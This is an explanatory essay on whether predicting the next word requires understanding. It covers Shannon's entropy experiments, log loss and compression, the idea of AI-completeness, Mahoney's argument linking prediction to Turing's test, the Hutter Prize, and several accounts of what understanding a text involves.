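# Whether predicting the next word requires understanding the text

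## The guessing game and how it is scored

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as large models of this kind. Their developers train a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to guess what comes next in text from the web, books and computer code, and they adjust the numbers to improve its guesses. The first and longest stage of training consists only of this guessing, yet the resulting models can answer questions, translate and write programs.

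Many writers conclude that a system could not keep predicting the next word of a story or a proof well unless it understood what the text describes. Some go further and call next-word prediction "AI-complete", an informal term for a problem whose solution would solve every other problem in AI. Both claims are about scoring high in a guessing game that is much older than language models.

### Shannon's experiment

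In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set out to measure how predictable English is. He asked a subject to guess the first letter of a passage the subject had never read. If the guess was wrong, Shannon gave the correct letter. The subject then guessed the next one, and could always see the correct text up to that point. There were 27 possible symbols, the 26 letters and the space. In one typical run the subject guessed 89 of 129 symbols correctly. Most of the misses were at the beginnings of words and syllables, where a line of thought can go in more directions.

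A second version of the game gives more information. The subject keeps guessing each letter until they get it right, and the experimenter writes down the number of tries. On a passage that opens "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", the subject got 79 of 102 symbols on the first try and 8 on the second, and needed more than five tries for only 8.

Shannon pointed out that this list of numbers is enough to reconstruct the whole passage. An identical twin of the subject would make the same guesses in the same order. For each number in the list, the twin makes that many guesses and keeps the last one, so a 5 means the fifth guess is the right letter. This reproduces the passage letter for letter. The list is therefore a code for the text, and a very uneven one, since most of the numbers are 1s.

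Shannon wanted to use the list to measure how uncertain the next letter is, on average, to someone who knows the letters before it and makes the best possible use of them. This uncertainty is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among *k* equally likely options has log₂ *k* bits, so eight options give three bits. When the options are not equally likely, an option with probability *p* counts for log₂(1/*p*) bits, and the entropy is the average of these amounts, each weighted by its probability. English would have an entropy of about 4.75 bits per letter if all 27 symbols were equally likely at every point, but every regularity in the language lowers that figure.

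The number of guesses doesn't give the entropy directly, because it shows only how the subject ranked the letters. In a language with two letters, a subject might need one guess for 80% of the letters and two for the rest. If the more likely letter always has a probability of 0.8, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. But if 60% of the letters are certain and the other 40% are coin tosses, the subject would still be right on the first guess 80% of the time (the 60%, plus half of the 40%), and the entropy would be only 0.4 bits. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney points out in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that many probability distributions fit the same record of guesses. Shannon could therefore give only a range for the entropy.

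He proved where the ends of the range lie. Write *q*ᵢ for the share of letters that took *i* tries, and *F* for the entropy of the next letter given the ones before it. Then

Σ *i* (*q*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ₊₁) log₂ *i*  ≤  *F*  ≤  −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the next number in the list for someone who knows how often each number turns up but ignores the context. Knowing the context can only reduce that uncertainty, and the list and the text carry the same information, so the right-hand side is also an upper limit on the uncertainty of the text. The left-hand side generalises the language of certainties and coin tosses. It treats the record as a mixture of situations in which some number *i* of letters are equally likely and all others are impossible. This mixture is the least uncertain language that could have produced those tries. For the two-letter example, the formula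 gives 0.4 on the left and 0.72 on the right.

For the real measurement, Shannon drew a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the subject consult frequency tables and a dictionary. With no letters known, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. With a hundred letters known, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon's formula uses those counts to bound the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, which means that a reader who has seen a hundred letters is, on average, about as unsure of the next one as of a coin toss.

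These figures are rough, as Shannon knew. The upper bound rises from 2.2 to 2.8 bits when the subject sees a sixth letter of context. Extra context cannot make the language less predictable, so the rise must be noise from small samples. The lower bound has a deeper weakness, because its proof assumes that the subject always guesses letters in their true order of likelihood. A subject who guesses less well raises the computed figure, possibly above the real entropy. Shannon judged from rough calculations that the bound was loose enough to more than offset this. He also seems to have tested only one person, reportedly his wife, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). A repeat of the experiment in that paper, with 683 people, gave an estimate of about 1.22 bits.

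### Scoring probabilities

Language models predict tokens instead of letters. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, with "tick" and "led" as separate tokens and "echidna" in three pieces. A model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at once, rather than guessing one token and being told whether it is right. These are conditional probabilities, written P(next token | text so far), meaning the probability of each token given the text before it.

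Most stretches of text longer than a few words have never occurred before, so a predictor can't get these probabilities just by finding every earlier occurrence of the text so far and counting what followed. Williamson reports that Google found no page containing even the three words "tickled an echidna". A predictor has to work out its probabilities from texts that resemble the present one in some useful respect, and much of the dispute about understanding is over what that involves.

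The standard score for these probabilities is log loss, also called cross-entropy. The loss on each token is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave that token, and the log loss is the average over the text. If the text so far is "Roses are" and the next token is "red", a predictor that gave "red" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.32 bits on that token, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 3.32 bits. The difference is exactly three bits because the first probability is eight times the second, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A predictor that gave "red" a probability of 0 would have an infinite loss.

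High confidence is not always best, though. Suppose that in this kind of text, "Roses are" is followed by "red" 80% of the time and by "white" the other 20%, and that we add a third, very confident predictor.

| Probability given to "red" | Cost if "red" comes | Cost if "white" comes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 2.69 bits |
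| 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 1.34 bits |

A predictor's average log loss is lowest, at 0.72 bits, when its probabilities match the real frequencies. This minimum is called the entropy. For any source of text, such as English web pages, average log loss equals the entropy of the source plus an excess, which is zero only when the predictor's probabilities are the true ones.

An ideal predictor gives the true conditional probabilities for every possible context, but it still can't always tell which word comes next. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a perfect language model as one that gives each actual next word a probability of 1, which is possible only if the context always determines the next word. After "Roses are", the ideal predictor in the example above still gives the most likely word a probability of only 0.8, and it is regularly penalized when the next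 word is "white".

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so its entropy can't be computed directly. But any predictor's log loss on a large enough sample gives an upper limit. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that today's models lower this limit as they see more context, up to about 10,000 characters.

### Why better prediction means shorter files

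Next-token probabilities also determine the probability of a whole text. It is the chance of the first token, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy language of three colour words and a predictor that always gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. For the text "red red red red blue" the product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.041. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the predictor's losses on the five words, 0.32 bits for each "red" and 3.32 for "blue", add up to log₂(1/0.041), or about 4.6 bits. A predictor that gave each colour a probability of one third would have a loss of 7.9 bits on the same text.

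Those totals are also almost exactly the sizes of the files you get by using the predictor to compress the text. The compression method is arithmetic coding, which *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) applied to large language models. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The sender keeps the actual first token's slice, divides it among the possible second tokens, and repeats this for each later token. After the last token, the width of the remaining slice equals the probability the predictor gave the whole text. The sender then transmits a short binary number that picks out this slice, and each halving of its width adds about one binary digit. A receiver with the same predictor, which plays the role of Shannon's twin, can repeat the divisions and read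 off the tokens. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that the code for a whole text need never be more than 2 bits longer than the predictor's total.

Delétang and colleagues found that gzip, a common compression program, reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 32.3% of their original size, while Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters, reduced them to 8.9%. The second figure excludes the model itself, which the receiver also needs and which is about fourteen times the size of the data. A language model's predictions can be used to compress text, but not every compressor can be turned into an equally good predictor. Mazor and colleagues show how to do this if the compressor's codes keep the texts in alphabetical order. Without that condition, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are sources that some program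 can compress perfectly but that every efficient predictor predicts badly.

### Base models and post-training

A base model is a network trained only on this game. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the procedure. The network receives a stretch of real text and gives probabilities for the next token at every position. The training program computes the log loss and adjusts all the network's parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. At each position the network is given the true text so far, regardless of its earlier predictions, just as Shannon's subject was. The resulting model is good at continuing text but follows instructions poorly, because it treats an instruction as another passage to complete. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a small open model.

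Post-training turns the network into an assistant. Developers first continue with the same log loss on examples of instructions and good responses, then switch to rewarding the responses that people or automatic checks prefer. After that switch, training no longer pushes the network to match the frequencies of ordinary text, and its score in the original game gets worse. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, measured this on about 80 million words of web pages, books, papers and code. They used perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the log loss in bits, or the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing among. Perplexity rose from 9.9 to 13.9 for Llama 2 7B and from 9.8 to 12.8 for OLMo 2 7B, an open research model, which is about 0.5 and 0.4 bits more per word. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that assistants predicted worse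 even on chat transcripts, and still did after further training on the kind of text used in the test. Claims about what prediction requires therefore apply primarily to base models. A finished chatbot's skill is weaker evidence for them, since some of that skill may come from post-training.

### The question

Log loss depends only on the probabilities a predictor assigns, so a table of word counts and a reader who follows the plot would get the same score if they gave the same probabilities. Shannon credited his subject with an enormous implicit knowledge of the statistics of English, including its idioms, clichés and grammar, but did not mention a grasp of the story. He also had the subject play backwards, guessing the letter before the ones already known, and the first guess was right 66 times, compared with 70 going forwards. Following events as they unfold cannot have helped much in the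 backwards game, though the subject could still tell what the passage was about.

Some tokens look much harder to predict by such means. Williamson takes a passage from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry, stops it in the middle of a proof and hides the next token. A reader familiar with mathematical prose can guess that the missing token names a point. To be nearly sure which point, the reader has to know some geometry and follow the argument from the page before. Williamson concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". The example shows how a human reader would find the token, but it leaves open whether every predictor with a good enough score must also understand what the text describes.

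## What AI-complete means, and how other tasks reduce to word prediction

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s. It appears in Erik Mueller's 1987 doctoral dissertation, which counts daydreaming among the AI-complete problems. In *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, Mallery (1988) applied the term to language. He held that fully solving natural language processing requires fully solving AI, and he expected a series of improving partial solutions in the meantime. Eric Raymond added an *AI-complete* entry to the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, in 1991. The entry describes such problems as "just too hard" and gives vision and natural language as examples. According to the entry, every attempt to solve these two had by then failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need, though both may look self-contained.

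In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from the early 1990s that he later revised, the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro defines an area of AI as AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. Among the areas he counts as AI-complete are natural language, problem solving, reasoning, learning, vision and robotics. For language, he argues that people have written down, or could write down, virtually all human knowledge, and that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system.

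The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete", a term from the mathematics of computation. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as fitting a set of classes into a timetable without clashes. Reducing one problem to another means finding a way to solve the first using a solver for the second. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP has a quick reduction to it. In 1972 Richard Karp proved that 21 problems are NP-complete, and each result is a theorem about a precisely defined class.

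Unlike NP-completeness, AI-completeness has no formally defined class of problems and no theorems proving that one problem reduces to another. Shapiro gives plausible reasons to think that solving one AI-complete task would solve the others, but he does not describe how to build, say, a theorem prover out of a vision system. He includes vision only "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough".

Several people have tried to define the term exactly. Shahaf and Amir, in *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007), proposed a model of computation that includes a human. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), built on this with a "Human Oracle", an imaginary function that can do whatever any human mind can do. He defines an AI problem as one that the oracle can solve, and an AI-complete problem as an AI problem to which all the others reduce. His first example of an AI-complete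 problem is the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Yampolskiy argues that any AI problem reduces to this test, because the judge can put the problem to the machine as a question. But his oracle combines the abilities of everyone alive, while a machine can pass for a person by replying "no idea" to a hard question. So a machine could pass the test without being able to solve every problem that some human can solve.

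Many people considered machine translation AI-complete because translating arbitrary text seems to require broad general knowledge. Language models now translate routinely, but whether the label was wrong depends on what it meant. If it was a forecast that nobody would translate well before building general AI, it is hard to score, because the systems that now translate also write programs and answer questions on most subjects. If it meant that a translator would let you build the rest of AI, it was never convincing. Given a French request for a proof, a perfect French-to-English translator returns an English request for a proof. LessWrong's *AI-complete* page notes that people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem is. The claim about word prediction also requires a way to use the predictor for other tasks. *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* frames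 this as whether solving some class of problem would enable you to build a genuine artificial intelligence.

### From probabilities to answers

Mahoney set out an actual reduction for word prediction in his case for using text compression as a test of AI. He concluded that a machine that could compute the probability P(*s*) of every string of text *s* could pass Turing's test.

Write *q* for the conversation so far, ending in the judge's question, and *a* for a possible reply. P(*q*) is the probability that a conversation begins with *q*, and P(*qa*) is the probability that it begins with *q* followed by *a*. The probability of the reply given the question is then

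P(*a* | *q*) = P(*qa*) / P(*q*)

The machine computes these probabilities and picks a reply at random in proportion to them. If P describes how people converse, the machine gives each reply exactly as often as people do, so a judge who sees only the replies has no basis for telling the machine from a person.

Suppose that out of every billion conversations, 1,000 open with "What colour are roses?", and that people only ever give three replies.

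| Reply | Conversations per billion that open with the question and this reply | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Red." | 700 | 0.7 |
| "Red, usually." | 200 | 0.2 |
| "All sorts." | 100 | 0.1 |

Here P(*q*) is one in a million and P(*qa*) for "Red." is 0.7 in a million, so P(*qa*)/P(*q*) is 0.7. A next-token predictor reaches the same figure in steps. After the question, it gives "Red" a probability of 0.9, and after "Red" it gives the full stop 7/9 and the comma 2/9. Multiplying 0.9 by 7/9 gives 0.7. The machine can therefore build a reply one token at a time, without listing all possible replies. If the judge then asks "And in the dark?", the new *q* is the whole exchange, including the machine's first reply.

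The same method works for any task if someone can write a text that the solution would naturally follow. For translation, the text might be a French sentence followed by "In English:", and for a summary, an article followed by "In short". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who similarly claims that a good enough next-token predictor can handle a great many of the tasks for which people need intelligence. The paper objects to the dismissive view that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor, but one can reject that view and still accept Shanahan's claim.

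Some of Mahoney's examples need more than a text predictor. A speech recogniser has to find the words *s* that best explain a sound *x*, which means maximising P(*x* | *s*) × P(*s*). "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" fit the same sound about equally well, so the recogniser has to choose between them using P(*s*), the probability of the words themselves, which a text predictor can supply. But P(*x* | *s*), the probability that those words would produce that sound, has to come from an acoustic model.

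None of these steps depends on the machine understanding the text. The formula only divides one number by another. A table listing the probability of every string of up to a hundred letters would be enough for short conversations. In Shannon's 27-symbol alphabet, the table would need about 10¹⁴³ entries, so nobody could build it, but the argument doesn't depend on how the machine gets its probabilities. Someone who thinks that machines understand nothing can accept the reduction in full. The premise about understanding is needed only for a further claim about what must happen inside a machine that computes P.

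### What the argument assumes about people

Mahoney first assumes that the judge and the human contestant share one distribution P, and that the judge can use P to notice replies a person wouldn't give. He argues that dropping either assumption helps the machine. A judge who expects people to differ will attribute an odd reply to those differences, and a judge who is bad at spotting unlikely replies will miss some.

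The argument depends on *q* containing the whole conversation. If the machine drew each reply separately from the average of all people, it might write like a child in one reply and a pensioner in the next, and no judge would accept that as normal variation. But when *q* includes a child's reply, the later probabilities are those for people who reply in that way, so the machine keeps writing like a child. People therefore need not share a distribution, as long as P covers whole conversations with all kinds of people.

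The machine's answers also depend on which texts P describes. On the web, "What colour are roses?" might be the first line of a quiz, followed by four options. The machine needs the probabilities for conversations with a judge, so the text before the question has to make clear that this is one. P also includes people's mistakes. If people asked for 17 × 24 in a chat get it wrong a third of the time, so does the machine. This is ideal for passing Turing's test, but it makes the machine unreliable at arithmetic. To get correct answers from an ideal predictor, you need a context in which correct answers usually follow, such as a textbook's answer key, and the source of text has to contain such contexts.

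Mahoney restricts the claim to systems that read and write text, which excludes vision and robotics, both of which Shapiro included. He defends this by arguing that a system can learn from text anything that a written test can check. A blind person can say what colour the sky is because someone has told them. Nobody learns to swim or to recognise a face from text alone, but Mahoney thinks no written test could reveal that someone lacked these skills. This is a reasonable defence of Turing's test as a target, but it doesn't cover "every problem in AI", which would include getting a robot across a room.

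His most doubtful step is the claim that humans must "implicitly know" P because human speech and writing follow it by definition. He takes the brain's success as a sign that the problem is solvable. But producing samples from a distribution is different from computing its probabilities. A die lands on six one time in six without calculating anything. Fluent speakers produce sentences at the right frequencies, because their own speech defines those frequencies, but they have no idea whether a given sentence has a probability of one in a billion or one in a trillion.

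Mahoney concedes that people can't compress text. He says compression needs probabilities that sender and receiver can reproduce exactly, which brains can't do because they are noisy and keep learning. He still credits people with the harder part, telling likely strings from unlikely ones. People can tell "roses are red" from "roses are rod", but a predictor has to do much more than that. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people are worse at guessing the next token than even a small early language model, though they write much better than it does. The paper's explanation is that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. The reduction therefore runs in only one direction, since a machine that can compute P can converse like a person, but being able to converse like a person doesn't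 guarantee being able to compute P.

### Exact and average success

The reduction works only if the predictor is right on the particular prompts used to pose the other task. An ideal predictor is right on all of them, but training a real one only lowers its average log loss on ordinary text, and a predictor with a low average loss can still fail on those prompts.

Suppose one token in a million is the answer to some hard kind of question, and an ideal predictor would be nearly certain of it. A second predictor matches the ideal one on every other token but gives these answers a probability of only one in a thousand. Its loss is about 10 bits higher on each answer. Averaged over all tokens, that is 0.00001 bits per token, far too little to notice in a test score. Yet the second predictor would answer such questions wrongly 999 times out of 1,000.

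Small errors also add up when the machine writes a reply one token at a time. Suppose a predictor is ideal except that it always gives 1% of its probability to tokens no person would write at that point. Its log loss is only 0.0145 bits per token above the minimum, but if the machine draws 200 tokens from it, there is an 87% chance that at least one is absurd. Always choosing the most likely token would avoid most of these slips, but the machine would no longer give each reply as often as people do.

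A judge can also ask a question that nobody has ever asked. If the source of text gives that question a probability of zero, the formula divides zero by zero, so there is no true answer for the predictor to match. If the question is possible but extremely rare, a true answer exists, but missing it barely increases the predictor's training loss. The predictor will then do well only if what it learned from other text carries over to the question.

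*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) reports that a next-token predictor can fail even on text from the same distribution as its many training samples. The paper attributes this failure to next-token prediction as a training method, not to the Transformer, the network design that most language models use. The result doesn't refute Mahoney's argument, which is about an ideal predictor, but it does mean that we can't assume training will produce one.

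This gap is familiar in complexity theory. An NP-completeness proof assumes a solver that is right on every instance, since the reduction may construct unusual ones. A solver that handles 99.9% of the instances found in practice could fail on all the unusual ones. Mahoney's argument also assumes a solver that is always right. Extending it to today's language models, which are right on average, requires additional evidence that better average performance brings general ability.

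### Why "AI-hard" is the better term

In complexity theory, a problem is "hard" for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Writers on AI often ignore the difference. LessWrong's page treats "AI-complete" and "AI-hard" as synonyms, and Mahoney's later essay uses "AI-hard" for roughly what Shapiro means by "AI-complete". The difference matters for word prediction because ideal prediction requires more than human intelligence.

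Mahoney had made this point himself in an earlier paper. Mahoney, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), compares three distributions over replies to the judge's questions: L for the human, M for the machine, and J for what the judge expects of a human. The judge picks whichever contestant's replies are less surprising on average, where a reply *x* has a surprise of log₂(1/J(*x*)) bits. The machine therefore wins if

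Σ M(*x*) log₂(1/J(*x*))  <  Σ L(*x*) log₂(1/J(*x*))

Even if the judge knows exactly how humans reply, so that J = L, the machine can win by favouring the most likely replies instead of matching L.

The question about roses shows how. The human gives the three replies with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for an average surprise of 1.16 bits. A machine that always says "Red." has an average surprise of 0.51 bits, so the judge takes it for the human. As a predictor of human replies, though, this machine is as bad as possible. It gives a probability of zero to replies that people give 30% of the time, and its log loss is infinite. Ideal compression allows no such shortcut, since it requires M = L. (A judge who asked a hundred machines of this kind the same question would become suspicious, but Turing's test doesn't work that way.)

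Some texts also have a next token that no person could work out, even though the writer knew it. For example, someone might multiply two huge primes and print the product before the factors. Under Yampolskiy's definitions, a problem that his Human Oracle can't solve is not an AI problem, so ideal prediction can be AI-hard but not AI-complete. He classifies computer programming the same way, because some programming assignments are too hard for any human. The defensible claim is therefore that ideal prediction is AI-hard for tasks that people can pose and answer in text, provided the source contains contexts in which good answers follow.

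### The Hutter Prize

Mahoney wanted to replace Turing's test, which is slow and depends on the judge, with something a computer could score. In 1999 he ran seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, after converting both to Shannon's 27 symbols. The best program compressed them to 1.86 and 1.94 bits per character, well above Shannon's upper estimate of 1.3. He then scrambled the text by swapping letters within words, or pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. Scrambling worsened the results more for the better compressors, which suggests they were using more of the order in the language. That order may not have been very deep, since Mahoney later wrote that none of the common compressors modelled text beyond the level of words.

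In 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a contest. Since 2020 the task has been to compress the first billion bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia, and each 1% improvement on the record earns €5,000. Hutter had proved that an ideal agent in an unknown environment should favor the shortest programs consistent with everything it has observed, which links compression to intelligent action. But his theorem does not show that compressing an encyclopedia is enough for intelligent action, because it covers all of an agent's observations and rewards, and the method it describes is impossible to compute.

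Vladimir Ivanov set the current record in July 2026, at 100.4 million bytes, or 0.80 bits per character. The organisers extrapolate from Shannon's lower estimate that humans might reach 75 million bytes. Mahoney proposed human-level prediction of this file as the goal, but noted that nobody had measured how well people predict it. About a quarter of the file is tables, links and other markup, so Shannon's figures for plain English are only a rough guide.

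Large language models are absent from the list of winners because the program's size counts towards the total, and a trained network can be larger than the whole file. A contestant may instead submit an untrained network that learns as it reads, but it has to finish in about 100 hours on a single processor core with 10 gigabytes of memory. The prize therefore rewards learning a great deal from one gigabyte of text, whereas chatbots were developed using vastly more text and hardware.

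Mahoney's reduction left out understanding, but the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* discusses it. The FAQ blanks out twelve words in a passage about HTML, a language for writing web pages. Pattern matching is enough to fill some gaps, since "HTML" and "XML" have already appeared before the word "documents". Filling in "two", in a sentence that goes on to list two types of reference, requires the concept of counting, and other gaps require expertise in markup languages. The contest's organisers conclude that a program that restores missing text as well as a person should count as understanding it equally well. They are proposing a way to use the word "understanding", and their example shows only how a human reader would fill the gaps.

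## What it means to understand a text, model its situation or imagine oneself in it

People who argue that prediction requires understanding often slide between keeping track of the situation a text describes, understanding the text, and imagining oneself in the situation. Tracking is the weakest of these and imagining the strongest. A short story helps to keep them apart:

*Ana puts a coin in the left drawer of her desk and goes out to the garden. While she is away, Ben moves the coin to the right drawer. Ana comes back to fetch the coin and opens the …*

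The next word is almost certainly "left". A predictor that repeated the latest location in the text would output "right". Psychologists have used stories like this since the 1980s to test whether children can separate what a character believes from what is true.

### Tracking, understanding and imagining

One way to arrive at "left" is to keep a record and update it after each event.

| Event | Where the coin is | Where Ana thinks it is |
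|---|---|---|
| Ana puts the coin away | left drawer | left drawer |
| Ana goes out | left drawer | left drawer |
| Ben moves the coin | right drawer | left drawer |

Psychologists call such a record a situation model. Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch used the term in a 1983 book for a reader's representation of the events, people and circumstances that a text is about. They distinguished it from the exact wording and from the textbase, the set of statements the text makes, regardless of wording. The story's textbase includes the statement that Ben moved the coin, but not that the left drawer is now empty or that Ana doesn't know it, which a reader has to work out. In a 1998 review, Rolf Zwaan and Gabriel Radvansky described situation models as covering time, place, causes, goals, and the people and things involved.

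To count as a situation model, a record of where the coin is has to be distinct from the story's wording, and the predictor has to use it. A stored copy of the story doesn't qualify, even though anyone who can read it could tell where the coin is. If the predictor uses the record, changing its last entry to "right drawer" should change the predicted word too.

A clerk could keep this record without caring what coins are for. Someone who understands the story can also explain why Ana opens the wrong drawer, expect her to be puzzled, say what would have happened if she had watched Ben through the window, and notice that the story leaves open whether Ben is a thief. In ordinary use, understanding a text means grasping how the things it describes are connected, well enough to explain them and to reason about changes to them. People disagree about what "grasping" involves.

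Imagining oneself in a situation means representing it from a point of view inside it, as something one could see, hear and act on. A reader who imagines standing in the room sees Ben move the coin, and would open the right drawer. To predict by imagination what Ana does, the reader has to imagine being Ana, and must already have worked out what she missed while she was in the garden. A record of who saw what is therefore enough to predict the word "left". Imagining the scene adds the scrape of the drawer and Ana's moment of confusion when she finds it empty, which might help with predicting a later sentence about how she feels. Many texts give a reader much less to imagine. In Williamson's geometry proof, a predictor may have to track which point is which, but the proof doesn't describe a place that a reader could imagine being in.

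### Understanding as dependable answers

One way to avoid arguing about "grasping" is to define understanding by performance alone, as *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) does. Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that people always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism. So they start from a domain, which consists of a set of questions, the probability of each question coming up, and a score between 0 and 1 for every possible answer, including "I don't know". A system understands the domain if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer, meaning one that scores zero, stays below a tiny threshold, such as 0.001.

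A system might be tested on short stories about moved objects, such as one in which Ben moves a coin without Ana seeing. "I don't know" may be the best reply to "Is Ben a thief?", while "in the oven" is a ridiculous reply to "Where will Ana look?" A system that answers 95% of the questions perfectly and the rest ridiculously would get an excellent average but still fail, because it must also avoid ridiculous answers. To be 95% sure that fewer than one answer in a thousand is ridiculous, a tester needs about 3,000 random questions without a single ridiculous answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose asking for explanations as well, because a good explanation answers many questions at once. For example, "She didn't see Ben move it" explains where Ana will look whether the object is a coin or a key.

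They draw on pragmatism, the philosophical view that a concept means no more than its observable consequences, and conclude that looking inside the system would add nothing. This lets two people who disagree run the same test, but it also means that a long enough list of stored answers would count as understanding, which many people will not accept.

A log loss close to the minimum doesn't guarantee that a predictor meets the second condition, because rare absurd answers barely affect the average.

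### Understanding as a kind of mechanism

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from an idea common among philosophers of knowledge, that understanding consists in seeing connections. They ask which structures inside a network could enable it to do this, and they distinguish three levels of understanding.

The lowest, *conceptual understanding*, connects the different ways one thing can appear. A network has this understanding when it has formed a "feature", a direction in its internal activity that responds to the thing however the text describes it. Researchers at Anthropic found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times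 its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore influences what the model writes, rather than merely correlating with it. For the coin story, a network would need one feature that responds to "the coin", "it" and "Ana's fifty pence".

A network has *state-of-the-world understanding* when it connects features to each other in ways that match the facts. Some of these connections are fixed during training, such as the one between Marie Curie and physics. Others have to change while the network reads, such as the one between the coin and its location when Ben moves it. This second kind is very close to a situation model. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello and keeps track of the board.

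At the highest level, *principled understanding*, a compact rule connects many facts and replaces a store of memorised cases. One example is a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right. Researchers analysed the network and found that it had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to add by rotating, which makes the wrapping automatic. It made this switch only when training also penalised large parameters, so low loss on the training sums was not enough to produce the rule. In the coin example, the corresponding principle is that people look for things where they last saw them, which also applies to keys, cats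 and letters.

A network that has the rule may not always use it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines one mechanism that puts the sum at around 92 with others that work out its last digit. Some models contain a mechanism that correctly determines whether a conclusion follows logically, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the sentences sound can override it. A model might likewise get "left" from the principle about where people look, from a shortcut such as "in stories like this, pick the first place mentioned", or from both, and we can't tell which from the right answer alone.

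This is the most useful account for investigating trained models, because it defines what to look for and allows for finding it in some places and not in others. But it will not persuade anyone who thinks a mechanism could have all these properties and still understand nothing. Beckmann and Queloz claim only that the structures are functionally similar to core parts of human understanding.

### Understanding as consistency

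Someone who says that the coin is in the right drawer, and a moment later that the right drawer is empty, has lost track of the situation. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, measures this kind of inconsistency by treating a model's probability for a claim as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "the coin is in the right drawer" and 0.5 to "the coin is not in the right drawer". A trader can sell the model one ticket of each kind for 1.2 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the trader keeps 0.2, or 0.1 per ticket, wherever the coin is.

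A model understands a set of claims to degree (*k*, *ε*) if no trader who bets on at most *k* logically related claims at a time can be sure of a profit above *ε* per ticket. A larger *k* lets the trader exploit longer chains of inference. Checking for complete consistency is NP-complete, so Dragonevskiy concludes that any realistic system, human or machine, can understand only to some degree. In a test of a seven-billion-parameter assistant from the Qwen family, the typical guaranteed profit was zero for claims about capital cities but 0.43, out of a possible 0.5, for claims about which of two mountains is higher.

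Dragonevskiy also proves that a perfect predictor can fail this test. Suppose that half of all commentary on the coin story comes from a critic who holds that Ben meant to steal the coin, and half from a critic who denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20%. A perfect predictor must then give "Ben meant to steal it" a probability of 0.8 after a formal opening and 0.2 after a casual one. A trader who buys the ticket from the model at 0.2 and sells it back at 0.8 keeps 0.6, whatever Ben intended. More data would not close the gap, because these are the true probabilities of the text.

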